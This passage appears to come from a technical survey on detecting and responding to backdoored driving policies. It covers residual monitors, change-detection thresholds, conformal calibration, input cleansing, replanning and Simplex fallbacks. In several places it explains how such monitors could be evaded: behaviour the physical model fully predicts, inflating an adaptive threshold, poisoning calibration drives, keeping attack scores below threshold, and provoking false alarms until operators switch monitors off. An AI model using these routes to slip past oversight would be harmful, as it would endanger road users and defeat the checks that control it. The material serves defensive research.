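AVMON first uses an extended Kalman filter, a method that predicts the vehicle's next state from a motion model and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The researchers tuned the filter to each vehicle. The filter approximates curved motion with short straight steps, so its errors grow in sharp turns. A neural network learns to predict those errors from normal driving. The remaining difference, or residual, is

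*r* = *y* − *ŷ* − *e*

where *y* is the sensor reading, *ŷ* is the filter's prediction and *e* is the learned correction. A change detector follows the residuals over time, giving more weight to recent ones, and raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. This reduces false alarms from brief disturbances.

The learned correction greatly reduced the error in predicted position on a track with turns. The average error was 1.77 m for the untuned filter, 1.06 m after tuning and 0.16 m with the correction. The largest error fell from 8.92 to 0.49 m. On a straight track, even the untuned filter had an average error of only 0.08 m.

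Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a small remote-controlled car, on a quadrotor drone whose real flight computer was connected to a simulator, and in the CARLA driving simulator. On the ground vehicle, it detected false position readings even when they were off by less than 1 m, while Savior, an earlier detector based on a Kalman filter, detected only errors above 5 m. In the quadrotor tests, AVMON detected all the attacks on GPS and motion sensors, after 0.2 s on average. It detected nearly all attacks with a false positive rate below 1%, while Savior matched it only with a rate above 30%. Each run of AVMON took 4.1 ms on the car and 12 ms on the quadrotor.

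These results don't apply to a poisoned policy, because the model predicts how the vehicle will respond to a command but can't assess whether the command is sensible. Suppose a backdoor commands a swerve at 3 m/s². If we ignore the steering delay, the model predicts that the car will move 0.38 m sideways in half a second. The car follows the command and the sensors measure 0.38 m, so the residual is zero.

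If AVMON had learned its correction only from gentler driving, it might still react to an extreme swerve, but it would then also react to a genuine emergency swerve.

Abdo and colleagues did detect a falsified steering angle when they changed the steering output of the vehicle's controller, presumably because the motion no longer matched the model's expected command. AVMON could also help against a poisoned low-level controller like those in *BADControl*, if it receives the path the policy requested. If it receives only the controller's final steering signal, the car will again move exactly as predicted.

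The researchers suggest that AVMON could also predict the commands themselves, but don't demonstrate it. PID-Piper, another detector in their comparison, predicts the output of a conventional controller. On sharply curved drone flights, 85.0% of its predictions were within the allowed error, compared with 97.7% for AVMON. Predicting what a driving policy should do in traffic would be much harder and amount to building a second policy.

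A physical model can still protect the measurements that other checks use. In the safe-distance example, suppose an attacker changes the rear car's speed reading from 13.9 to 10 m/s. The calculated safe gap would fall from 18.5 to about 5 m, so a dangerous position would pass the distance check. AVMON could detect the false speed because it wouldn't fit the car's other measurements.

### Comparison of forecasts with later sensor data

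In the attack by Shuai and colleagues, a world model leaves out an approaching rider. A monitor could expose this attack by comparing the policy's forecasts with what the sensors later record. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the monitor's performance is unknown.

The monitor would store each forecast frame until the camera recorded the same moment. A separate object detector would then look for road users in both images, and the monitor would flag any that appeared only in the recorded image. This is safer than comparing the images pixel by pixel, because a forecast may get a shadow or a wall slightly wrong without affecting the driving.

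The detector must not share the world model's training data or perception network, or it might lose track of the same rider as the world model. It should also allow for people who step out from behind a vehicle, since no forecast could have reliably included them.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because the clean world model sometimes lost the rider too. Requiring three misses in a row would cut the clean model's miss rate from 18.8% to 0.7% if each miss were independent, while the poisoned model's would fall only from 92.5% to 79%. This requirement would also add 0.2 s to the detection delay at ten frames a second. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a rider who is hard to forecast in one frame is probably hard to forecast in the next, so the clean model would fail this test more than 0.7% of the time.

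The monitor could save time by comparing the first forecast frame with the current camera image. A rider who is clearly visible now should still appear in the forecast a tenth of a second later, unless something is about to block the view.

*AD²* makes a related comparison using only camera images. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive frames to detect blurred images, electrical interference and artificial objects. It was trained on labelled examples of those three attacks. It probably wouldn't detect the poisoned world model, because the camera images are genuine.

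Forecast checking also misses a backdoor that doesn't change the forecast. A policy could correctly predict where every car will be and still steer into one of them. A distance check would be more useful in that case.

### Coverage of the known attacks

The next table applies the four checks to the attack families in the threat table. The entries are inferences from how the checks work.

| Attack family | Distance rules | Second planner | Physical model | Forecast check |
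|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of nearby traffic | Possible for the left turn, unlikely for braking | Likely | No | No |
| Corrupted forecast | Likely with separate object detection | Likely with separate perception | No | Likely |
| Corrupted lane detection | Only with another source for the lane position | Likely with separate lane detection | No | Possible if the forecast includes lanes |
| Printed patch | Likely if the robot heads for an obstacle | Likely | No | No |
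| Backdoor in one subnetwork | Depends on the behaviour | Likely with a different network | No | Only if it corrupts the forecast |
| Change of language | Depends on the resulting manoeuvre | Likely if it ignores the language input | No | Unlikely |
| Poisoned low-level controller | Possible once the vehicle gets too close to something | No, the plan is normal | Possible if it knows the requested path | No |

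The second planner has the widest coverage, but all its "likely" entries depend on the planner being independent of the poisoned policy. It also costs the most to build and run. Distance rules are cheaper and easier to verify, so they are a sensible minimum, especially if they use lidar or radar measurements that haven't passed through the policy's perception network.

### Harmful actions that look normal

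Some dangerous actions are physically ordinary and break no distance rule. Suppose a poisoned policy brakes at 8 m/s² on a motorway with an empty road ahead and another car 28 m behind, both cars travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. During the reaction time, that car travels about 42 m, which is more than the gap, so the cars collide.

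The vehicle keeps a safe distance from the car in front throughout and slows exactly as its physical model predicts. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible because their gap was too short. The other backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained would be even harder to catch because it brought back stop-and-go waves, a harm that spreads across many cars even if each one keeps a safe distance.

A monitor could require a visible reason for hard braking, such as an obstacle, a red light or a slowing car ahead. It might check for one by testing whether a second planner would have kept driving. But overruling the brakes is much riskier than applying them. If the policy has detected a child that the monitor missed, cancelling the stop could kill the child. The monitor would need strong evidence that the road was clear, and a sensor that detects nothing may have missed something.

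## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must rise before the vehicle reacts. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then needs more frames to detect a real attack.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated measurements whose average rises slightly at the 500th. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 measurements later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it much sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at measurement 112.

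### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single frame's score crosses the threshold. It ignores earlier frames, so a score that stays slightly too high for several seconds may never set it off. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive frames. For frame *n* with score *x*ₙ, the evidence is

ℓₙ = ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ))

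Here *f*₀ describes how likely each score is in clean driving and *f*₁ how likely it is during an attack. The evidence is positive when the score is more typical of an attack. The monitor keeps a running total *W*, which starts at zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

The detector raises an alarm when the total *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, an hour of clean driving would build up a large negative total that an attack would have to cancel first.

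Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and an attack raises their average by one standard deviation. The evidence from a score *x* standard deviations above the clean average then simplifies to *x* − 0.5. In the invented example below, the attack starts at frame 3 and the threshold is 3.

| Frame | Score *x* | Evidence ℓ | Running total *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
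| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 (alarm) |

No single score in the table is remarkable, but four in a row are enough to raise the alarm. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts two later results on the test's worst-case average delay. In 1971, Gary Lorden showed that this delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly the shortest if the frames are independent and both distributions are known.

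### How long an alarm takes

If engineers want an average of at least *M* frames between false alarms, they can set *h* = ln *M*. The average delay is then roughly

delay in frames ≈ ln *M* / *I*

where *I* is the average evidence per frame during an attack. For normally distributed scores, a shift of *d* standard deviations gives *I* = *d*²/2.

At ten frames a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours is one per 36 million frames, which gives a threshold of ln 36,000,000 = 17.4. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 units of evidence per frame, so the alarm takes about 35 frames, or 3.5 s. At 50 km/h, the car travels 49 m in that time. Reaching the threshold within the three frames available in the swerve example requires 17.4/3 = 5.8 units per frame, a shift of about 3.4 standard deviations.

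| Average time between false alarms | ln *M* | Delay at 0.5 units per frame | Evidence per frame for a three-frame delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.4 | 13 frames | 2.1 |
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 21 frames | 3.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 17.4 | 35 frames | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 24.3 | 49 frames | 8.1 |

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so at 0.5 units of evidence per frame, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 14 frames. Lowering the threshold saves little time, since even a monitor that raises a false alarm every minute would need 13 frames. Doubling the evidence per frame halves the delay, so engineers gain more from improving the score than from lowering the threshold.

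### Where the formula fails

The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare and delays long. It is least reliable for delays of a few frames, which matter most in a swerve. It also gives only the average delay. With normally distributed scores and 5.8 units per frame, about half of attacks would still be undetected after three frames. Detecting 95% in that time would take about 10 units per frame.

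The single-frame rule has an advantage when deadlines are very short. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that it gives the best chance of detecting a change in the frame where the change begins. That chance may still be small. At one false alarm per 36 million frames and a shift of 3.4 standard deviations, the rule detects about 2% of attacks in the first frame and 6% within three.

The formula also assumes that frames are independent, but successive video frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose low sun raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations for two seconds. Each frame adds 1.0 to the total, which passes 17.4 after 18 frames and sets off a false alarm. A single bend towards the sun could therefore produce a run of 18 such scores, which would practically never occur in clean driving if frames were independent.

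Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a version of the test for dependent data, and the statistician Tze Leung Lai analysed this version in 1998. It measures how surprising each score is given the scores before it, so a frame that repeats the last one adds little evidence. The delay formula has the same form if the average evidence per frame settles to a fixed value. But engineers would need a good model of how scores change from frame to frame in ordinary traffic. They should at least check any calculated threshold against long recordings.

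The test also requires a guess at *f*₁, the distribution of scores during an attack. In the example, engineers designed the test for a shift of one standard deviation. If the attacker keeps the shift below half a standard deviation, the average evidence is negative and the total keeps falling back to zero, so an attack could continue for a long time without an alarm. Engineers can run the calculation for many possible attacks and use the largest total or a weighted average. The computer then usually can't use the simple frame-by-frame update and has to reprocess a window of recent frames.

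Clean driving is also hard to describe. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) studies tests that keep a guaranteed false alarm rate for a family of possible clean distributions. They measure the evidence against whichever clean distribution most resembles the attack. A family broad enough to cover snow, tunnels and roadworks leaves less evidence per frame, so the alarm takes longer to sound.

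A car could also meet an average target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours while raising several in the same snowstorm. Lai proposed limiting the probability of a false alarm in every period of a given length, whenever the period starts. With a limit of 0.1% for any hour, his threshold is ln(2 × 36,000/0.001) = 18.1. This is only slightly above the 17.4 needed for the average target, but the guarantee holds in snow only if the model of clean scores accounts for snow.

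### Why most alarms will be false

A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day with one false alarm per 1,000 hours has ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the fleet has one real activation a year and the monitor detects it, only about one alarm in 3,650 is real.

For half of its alarms to be real, the fleet would have to reduce false alarms to one a year, or one per 3.65 million hours. The logarithm then rises to 25.6. At 0.5 units per frame, the delay grows from 35 to 51 frames, and raising an alarm in three frames requires 8.5 units per frame instead of 5.8.

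A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Engineers can review ten recordings a day, and a minor precaution may be worthwhile even if it is nearly always unnecessary. A drastic response is harder to justify because it can put people at risk when the alarm is false.

Other information can greatly change the odds. If ten false alarms a day fell at random among 10,000 junctions, two would occur at the same junction on only about one day in 220. Two alarms at one junction are therefore worth a closer look, although an awkward junction might cause repeated false alarms.

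The calculation counts an alarm as real only if there is an attack. A monitor that checks for collisions can also catch ordinary planning errors, so a larger share of its alarms may be useful than the calculation suggests.

### Measured performance on recorded drives

Xiong and colleagues also measured how many dangerous plans RiskMonitor-G detects at a given false alarm rate, using the same recorded drives and unpoisoned planners. These were open-loop tests, in which the plans didn't control the car.

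Consecutive frames were grouped into events, because one dangerous situation usually produces several flagged frames. A collision episode is an unbroken run of frames in which the plan leads to a collision. An episode counts as detected if an alarm occurs between 3 seconds before it starts and the moment it ends. An alarm counts as false if no episode occurs during it or in the next 3 seconds.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that RiskMonitor-G detected, followed by the percentage for the distance rule.

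| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | One every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53 / 39 | 69 / 68 | 84 / 75 |
| VAD | 34 / 31 | 46 / 46 | 71 / 48 |
| GenAD | 48 / 43 | 69 / 60 | 77 / 67 |
| SparseDrive | 54 / 44 | 58 / 66 | 73 / 70 |

At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected between 70.9% and 83.9%. These figures may overstate how often the alarm is useful, since an alarm near the end of an episode counts as a detection even if it comes too late to help.

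A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours is 30,000 times lower than the lowest rate in the table. The recordings contain only 50 minutes of driving, so Xiong and colleagues could not measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour. The percentages are also imprecise because each planner had only 67 to 115 collision episodes. For UniAD at the lowest false-alarm rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40.6% to 65.1%.

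The simulator tests in which RiskMonitor-G reduced collisions used a more permissive threshold. The researchers divided the scenes into five groups and chose a threshold for each to maximise the share of dangerous samples flagged minus the share of safe samples flagged. The thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. On the scenes used to choose them, the thresholds flagged 44% to 97% of dangerous samples and 6% to 20% of safe ones.

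This method weights the two error rates equally. That makes sense in the simulator, where about half of the samples are dangerous, but not on the road, where nearly all driving is safe. The spread of thresholds also suggests that engineers shouldn't set a threshold from a handful of scenes.

### Keeping the rate steady as conditions change

A threshold that works in summer may cause too many false alarms in winter. The streaming failure monitor by Jadhav and colleagues adjusts itself after every run of a robot arm. It keeps most of its network fixed, refits the last layer using the run's outcome, and moves the alarm threshold only if the run succeeded. An alarm during a failed run is correct, so it gives no reason to raise the threshold.

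The researchers aimed for false alarms in 10% of successful runs. After each success, the threshold τ changes as follows:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (*A* − 0.1)

*A* is 1 if the run set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm therefore raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The changes cancel out when one successful run in ten causes an alarm.

In simulation, the streaming monitor's false alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% across the test suites as lighting, objects, cameras and wear changed. A fixed-threshold monitor's rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. When the lighting and objects changed together, the streaming monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%, because failures became common and left fewer successes for adjusting the threshold.

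Updating the threshold only after successful runs was important. When the researchers updated it after every run in one suite, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures, compared with 94.1% under the success-only rule.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that, after *N* successful runs, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/*N* of the target, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes. A car with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 trips would need 21,000 successful trips to reduce this margin to the size of the target. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. The researchers report no false alarm rate for physical robots, because they had only five calibration runs for each.

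Jadhav and colleagues did not test the monitor against an attacker, and its update rule is an obvious target. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker repeatedly shows the vehicle something harmless that produces the maximum score of 1. Each safe trip counts as a false alarm and raises the threshold by 0.045. After 12 trips the threshold is above 1, and no score can set off an alarm. Trips without an alarm would lower it again, but only one-ninth as fast.

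Near misses could have the same effect without further effort by the attacker. If a backdoor makes the car swerve and the next lane is empty, the trip ends safely, so the system records a success and the monitor counts its correct alarm as false. If a vehicle adjusts its own threshold, the threshold should therefore have a fixed upper limit, and engineers should review alarms before the monitor counts them as false.

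### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from clean drives without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score from each of 999 clean drives and use the tenth-highest of these as the threshold. If the next clean drive comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

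*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to detect failures of robot arms. Its threshold changes during the task because even successful runs score higher at some stages than at others. At each step, the threshold equals the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. The method guarantees that the share of successful runs with a false alarm at any point stays below a chosen limit.

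A car journey has no fixed sequence of stages, so engineers would have to vary the threshold with something else, such as speed or road type. A very low limit on false alarms also requires a lot of data. For one false alarm per 1,000 one-hour drives, the simple method needs at least 999 clean drives and sets the threshold at the highest peak among them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new drive and the calibration drives were equally likely to have come in any order. A new city, a new camera or the first snow of winter can break this assumption. Even when it holds, the limit applies only to the average across all drives, so a 1% false alarm rate overall could mean almost no false alarms on motorways and many in narrow streets.

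An attacker can exploit calibration in several ways:

- **Contaminating the calibration drives.** In the example with 999 drives, ten that contain the trigger can be enough. If their peaks are the ten highest, the tenth-highest peak is an attack score, and a later attack with the same score won't exceed the threshold.
- **Keeping the attack's score low.** The guarantee limits false alarms and doesn't promise to detect any attack. An adaptive attacker can train the backdoor until its scores stay below the threshold.
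- **Causing false alarms.** An attacker can place strange but harmless objects along a route. The new drives no longer resemble the calibration drives, false alarms multiply, and the operator may raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

Engineers can make it harder for an attacker to tamper with the calibration drives by collecting them on a closed track or by limiting how many come from any one source. Neither measure stops an attacker who knows what normal looks like from imitating it.

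*Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) quantifies this limit for a related attack, in which the attacker takes over a system's controls and sends the defender false reports that imitate the system's normal behaviour. The defender compares these reports with what it has learned to expect. If the defender's learned values are wrong by at most ε, the average discrepancy without an attack is at most (1 + γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. During an attack, at least one average discrepancy reaches δφ − (1 + γ)ε, where δ measures the error in the attacker's imitation and φ measures how strongly such errors affect the expected rewards.

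A threshold can reliably separate the two cases only if

δφ ≥ 2(1 + γ)ε

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, clean discrepancies can reach 1.9, so δφ must be at least 3.8. If the attacker's imitation is more accurate than that, the ranges can overlap, and no threshold guarantees both detecting the attack and avoiding false alarms. Rani studied false reports, not poisoning, and the guarantee requires many observations. The result still suggests that better calibration cannot compensate for a monitor that has too little information about normal behaviour.

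### Combining monitors

If engineers combine several monitors so that any one of them can set off the alarm, the false alarms add up. For example, four monitors that each produce one false alarm per 1,000 hours could together produce one every 250 hours.

If the alarm sounds only when two monitors flag the same frame, each can use a much lower threshold. Suppose each wrongly flags one frame in 6,000, which is one every ten minutes at ten frames a second. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same frame once in 36 million frames. But an unusual scene might trigger false flags from both, and the rule still misses any attack that only one of them detects.

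Adding the monitors' evidence together is often a better compromise. Two independent monitors that each supply 0.5 units of evidence per frame supply 1.0 together, which cuts the delay from 35 to 17 frames. Strong evidence from one can also make up for weak evidence from the other. But if the monitors respond to the same features of the scene, the sum counts the same evidence twice and causes extra false alarms.

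In Xiong and colleagues' results, combining signals helped mainly with collisions involving objects the planner had detected. At thresholds that flagged 10% of safe plans from UniAD, RiskMonitor-G, which combines tokens with distances, caught 78.8% of these collisions, compared with 56.9% for RiskMonitor-T. For collisions with objects the planner had missed, the rates were only 17.5% and 12.5%. Both signals came from the same planner, so combining them helped little when it had failed to detect the object.

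### Graded alarms

The vehicle can use several thresholds on the same running total, which allows responses between ignoring the score and making an emergency stop. If each frame added 0.5 units of evidence, the total would reach the one-per-minute threshold after about 1.3 s, the one-per-hour threshold after 2.1 s and the one-per-1,000-hours threshold after 3.5 s.

The first alarm level could save the sensor data and start a slower, more accurate monitor. The second could trigger a mild precaution, such as leaving a larger gap, and the third could hand control to the fallback controller. An attacker might still trigger the lower levels on purpose, so their responses have to be safe even when they happen often.

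The threshold can also depend on how much time is left to recover. On an empty road, the vehicle can wait 35 frames for strong evidence. When its path leads towards a pedestrian and the recovery deadline is three frames away, waiting is more dangerous, so the vehicle should act on weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms in such situations, but these situations make up a small part of most journeys.

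## What the vehicle does about a suspected attack

An alarm helps only if the vehicle's response is safer than carrying on. The mildest responses change the policy's input in ways passengers would never notice, while the strongest stops the car. Stronger responses work against more kinds of attack but also do more harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
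| Clean every input or internal representation | The trigger stands out from ordinary data and there is no time to wait for an alarm | Slightly worse driving all the time |
| Replace a single action | The vehicle recognises a known trigger and can simulate alternatives quickly | Computing time, and bad choices if the simulation is wrong |
| Limit speed and manoeuvres | The evidence is weak | Longer trips and weaker evasive steering |
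| Hand over to a fallback controller | The evidence is strong, or the situation is dangerous whatever the cause | Less capable driving |
| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | The vehicle cannot safely continue the trip | A stationary vehicle can block traffic or get hit |

### Cleaning every input

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a filter that needs no alarm because it alters every input. It assumes that ordinary observations vary in only some of the possible directions, and that the trigger lies outside them. It works as follows:

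1. The defender runs the policy in an environment without triggers and records the states it observes, each a list of *D* numbers.
2. The defender calculates how these numbers vary together and finds the directions with the most variation. These directions span the "safe subspace".
3. On deployment, the filter projects each new state onto the safe subspace, which removes everything outside it.
4. The policy, whose weights never change, acts on the projected state.

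Suppose a car has two speed sensors that always agree in clean driving, so the safe subspace contains only pairs of equal readings. A trigger changes the readings from (10, 10) to (12, 8). The nearest pair of equal readings is (10, 10), so the projection removes the trigger. If the trigger instead changes both readings to 12, the projection leaves it in place because the readings are still equal.

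Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible, even with the trigger present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

*D* / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

Halving the permitted loss ε therefore takes four times as much data. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 10,000. At ten decisions a second, that change extends the policy's planning from about 1 to 10 seconds ahead. The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, but less may be enough. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the same idea to programs that control mobile phone networks, uses 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with only eight.

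*ORAN-DEFEND* and *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) set out the strong assumptions that the proof needs. Clean states may stray outside the safe subspace only by a limited amount, and the attacker may change states only in directions perpendicular to it. The altered states must also stay within a fixed average size, and the policy's output must change smoothly with its input. An attacker on the road has no reason to keep to perpendicular changes. The filter also missed the missing-tile trigger in Breakout. Vyas and colleagues had given it 32,768 clean samples and a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

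Cleaning also affects ordinary performance. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the filter raised a backdoored agent's Breakout score from 16.3 to 21.5 when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it lowered the score from 22.9 to 21.5. The two published scores with the filter are identical to the last digit, so they may not come from separate measurements.

The loss could be more serious in a car. A child stepping into the road occupies few pixels and appears in few clean recordings, so projection might remove part of the child from the image along with any trigger. Projection is probably safer on a short list of sensor readings than on camera images, because engineers can check what it removes from the list.

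### Correcting the network's internal representation

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, make the correction inside the network. Their method, FIRE, assumes that a trigger shifts the internal representation of every image by roughly the same list of numbers *b*. Subtracting this shift from a representation *x* should then restore what the network would have produced without the trigger:

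*x*_repaired = *x* − *b*

FIRE averages two estimates of *b*. One is the difference between the average representation of suspicious images and that of 100 clean images. The other is the change in a suspicious image's representation when FIRE blurs the image and alters its colours, which tends to damage a trigger more than a real object. FIRE tries the correction at five depths in the network, starting with the earliest, and returns the first answer that differs from the network's original one.

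FIRE takes 11 to 27 ms per image on a data-centre graphics card, which is fast enough to run continuously. But it shouldn't run on every frame, because it assumes that a detector has already flagged the image and searches for a different label. On a clean image, this would tend to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE on image classifiers, including one for German road signs. When the trigger was a small patch, that classifier labelled only 3.7% of triggered signs correctly. FIRE raised this to 76.5% for the first flagged image and 87.0% for the tenth, because its estimate of *b* improves as examples arrive. Against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, accuracy with FIRE was only 20.3% for the first image and 42.3% for the tenth. On a set of small everyday images, average accuracy with FIRE over seven attacks was 21.8% for the first image and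 72.8% for the tenth.

At ten frames a second, the tenth frame arrives 0.9 s after the first, well after the deadline in the swerve example. A fleet could avoid this wait by sharing an estimate of *b* from an earlier attack, though the first vehicle attacked would still be poorly protected. When Ahlers and colleagues calculated *b* from 100 matched pairs of clean and triggered images, accuracy at the best depth came within one percentage point of normal in 10 of 21 settings.

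FIRE would also need a new stopping rule for driving. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but almost any correction changes a planned path slightly, so the first change is weak evidence that the repair has worked.

### Replacing a single action

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, replaces the policy's action only when it recognises a trigger. It does most of its work before deployment. It treats another agent's movements as the possible trigger, much as the multi-vehicle attack uses passing cars.

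1. In a simulator, a tree search tries sequences of moves by the other agent. It gives a high score to sequences that reduce the policy's reward and spends more of its effort on variations of them.
2. The defender replays the best sequences and keeps those that reliably cause a failure, such as a simulated robot falling over.
3. The method stores a region around each triggering move, since similar moves may also work.
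4. During operation, a quick check determines whether the other agent's latest move falls in a stored region. If it doesn't, the policy acts as usual.
5. If it does, the planner simulates many short futures from the present state. Each starts with the policy's own action plus some random noise. The planner carries out the first action with the highest predicted reward.

Chen and colleagues tested replanning in two simulated contests in which robots race to a goal. In one of them, Humanoid, the backdoored robot won 34.7% of races with the trigger present and 53.3% when replanning was added. A robot without a backdoor won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor.

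In Ant, where the robots have four legs, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3% and an older method, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), reached 40.3%. *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent to make the suspect policy lose, then retrains the policy on a mixture of normal play and the triggers it finds. Retraining is possible only off the road, so *PolicyCleanse* is an alternative for repairing a fleet but not for responding to an alarm.

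The 26.1 ms run time came from a simulated radio network, and Humanoid needs 40 times as many simulated steps per action. Chen and colleagues did not test driving. A car's planner would also have to predict how other drivers react, and an error in that prediction could make a dangerous action look safe.

The method cannot replan around a trigger that the search misses. In Humanoid, 99.7% of searches on backdoored policies found a trigger, compared with 73.5% in the radio network whose backdoor responded least readily. Repeating the search helps, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss rare triggers.

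The alternatives could also be too similar to the backdoored policy's action, because the planner generates them by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that action. If steering commands run from −1 to 1 and the backdoor commands −0.9, nearly all the alternatives will be hard turns in the same direction. A planner for a car should include options that don't come from the policy, such as braking in lane.

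A detector that checks each step as it happens might let a vehicle replan when it meets an unknown trigger. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to a policy's normal behaviour and measures how uncertain that model is about each new state-action pair. It can judge a step without access to the network's internals or to later steps, whereas an earlier method had to wait for the game to end. Its AUROC averaged about 0.86 across seven games. Nobody appears to have combined it with a replanner in a vehicle.

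### Limiting speed and manoeuvres

A limiter between the policy and the controls can cap the policy's commands. The vehicle can use it without identifying the trigger or finding a better action, so it is a suitable response to an early alarm that is probably false.

Lower speed gives the vehicle much more time to respond. In the pedestrian example, a car at 50 km/h had about 1.0 s before it needed full braking. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), it needs only 5.8 m to stop, so it has 2.9 s before it must brake fully. In the swerve example, a cap on the policy's sideways acceleration helps. If the limiter allows the policy only 1 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², and the correction can still use 3 m/s², the time available grows from 0.55 s to about 1.2 s.

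The right limits depend on the road. Slowing to 30 km/h is reasonable near a school but dangerous on a motorway, where leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead would be better. A cap on steering can also prevent a necessary swerve around an obstacle. The limiter should normally not override braking, because doing so is very risky.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The standard arrangement for a handover is called Simplex. A monitor switches control between an untrusted controller, here the driving policy, and a trusted fallback controller. Hasuo's way of enforcing safety rules is an example. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs.

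*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback controller need not offer the same functions as the policy. A fallback that can only keep the vehicle in its lane and stop it may be enough, and it is far easier to verify than one that can cross a busy junction.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent the harm. Let *F* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe, and let *R* be the set of states the vehicle could reach before the fallback takes effect, whatever the policy commands. The policy may continue only if

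*R* ⊆ *F*

Every state the policy could bring about must be one the fallback can handle. Calculating *R* while the vehicle is moving is called real-time reachability.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h approaches a stationary pedestrian. The monitor checks every 0.1 s, the brakes take another 0.2 s to respond, and the policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² during those 0.3 s. The car could then travel 4.3 m and reach 14.5 m/s before braking begins. Braking at 6 m/s², it would need another 17.5 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch from the policy to braking while the pedestrian is still at least 21.8 m away. If the sensor data were half a second old, this distance would grow by at least 7 m.

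Like the safety rules, this condition works even if poisoning goes undetected, as long as the measurements are correct. A poisoning alarm gives the vehicle a reason to switch earlier, while it has more room.

The vehicle also needs a rule for when to return control to the original policy. Plan2Cleanse does so as soon as the trigger has passed. That minimises disruption in a game, but a car may soon meet the same trigger again. After a strong alarm, it is safer to keep the original policy disengaged for the rest of the trip, and then until engineers decide whether to remove it from service.

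A fallback trained on the same data as the policy may contain the same backdoor, in which case the handover replaces one poisoned controller with another. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary faults can also make duplicated learned components fail together, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. The fallback therefore needs its own training data and perception, as does a second planner used for checking. *BADControl* showed that a hand-written controller isn't automatically safe either.

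Most Simplex designs for driving check whether the vehicle would collide with something or leave the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that instead checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its task and stay out of restricted areas. Such a check could catch a backdoor that makes a vehicle drive safely to somewhere it shouldn't go.

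### Stopping the vehicle

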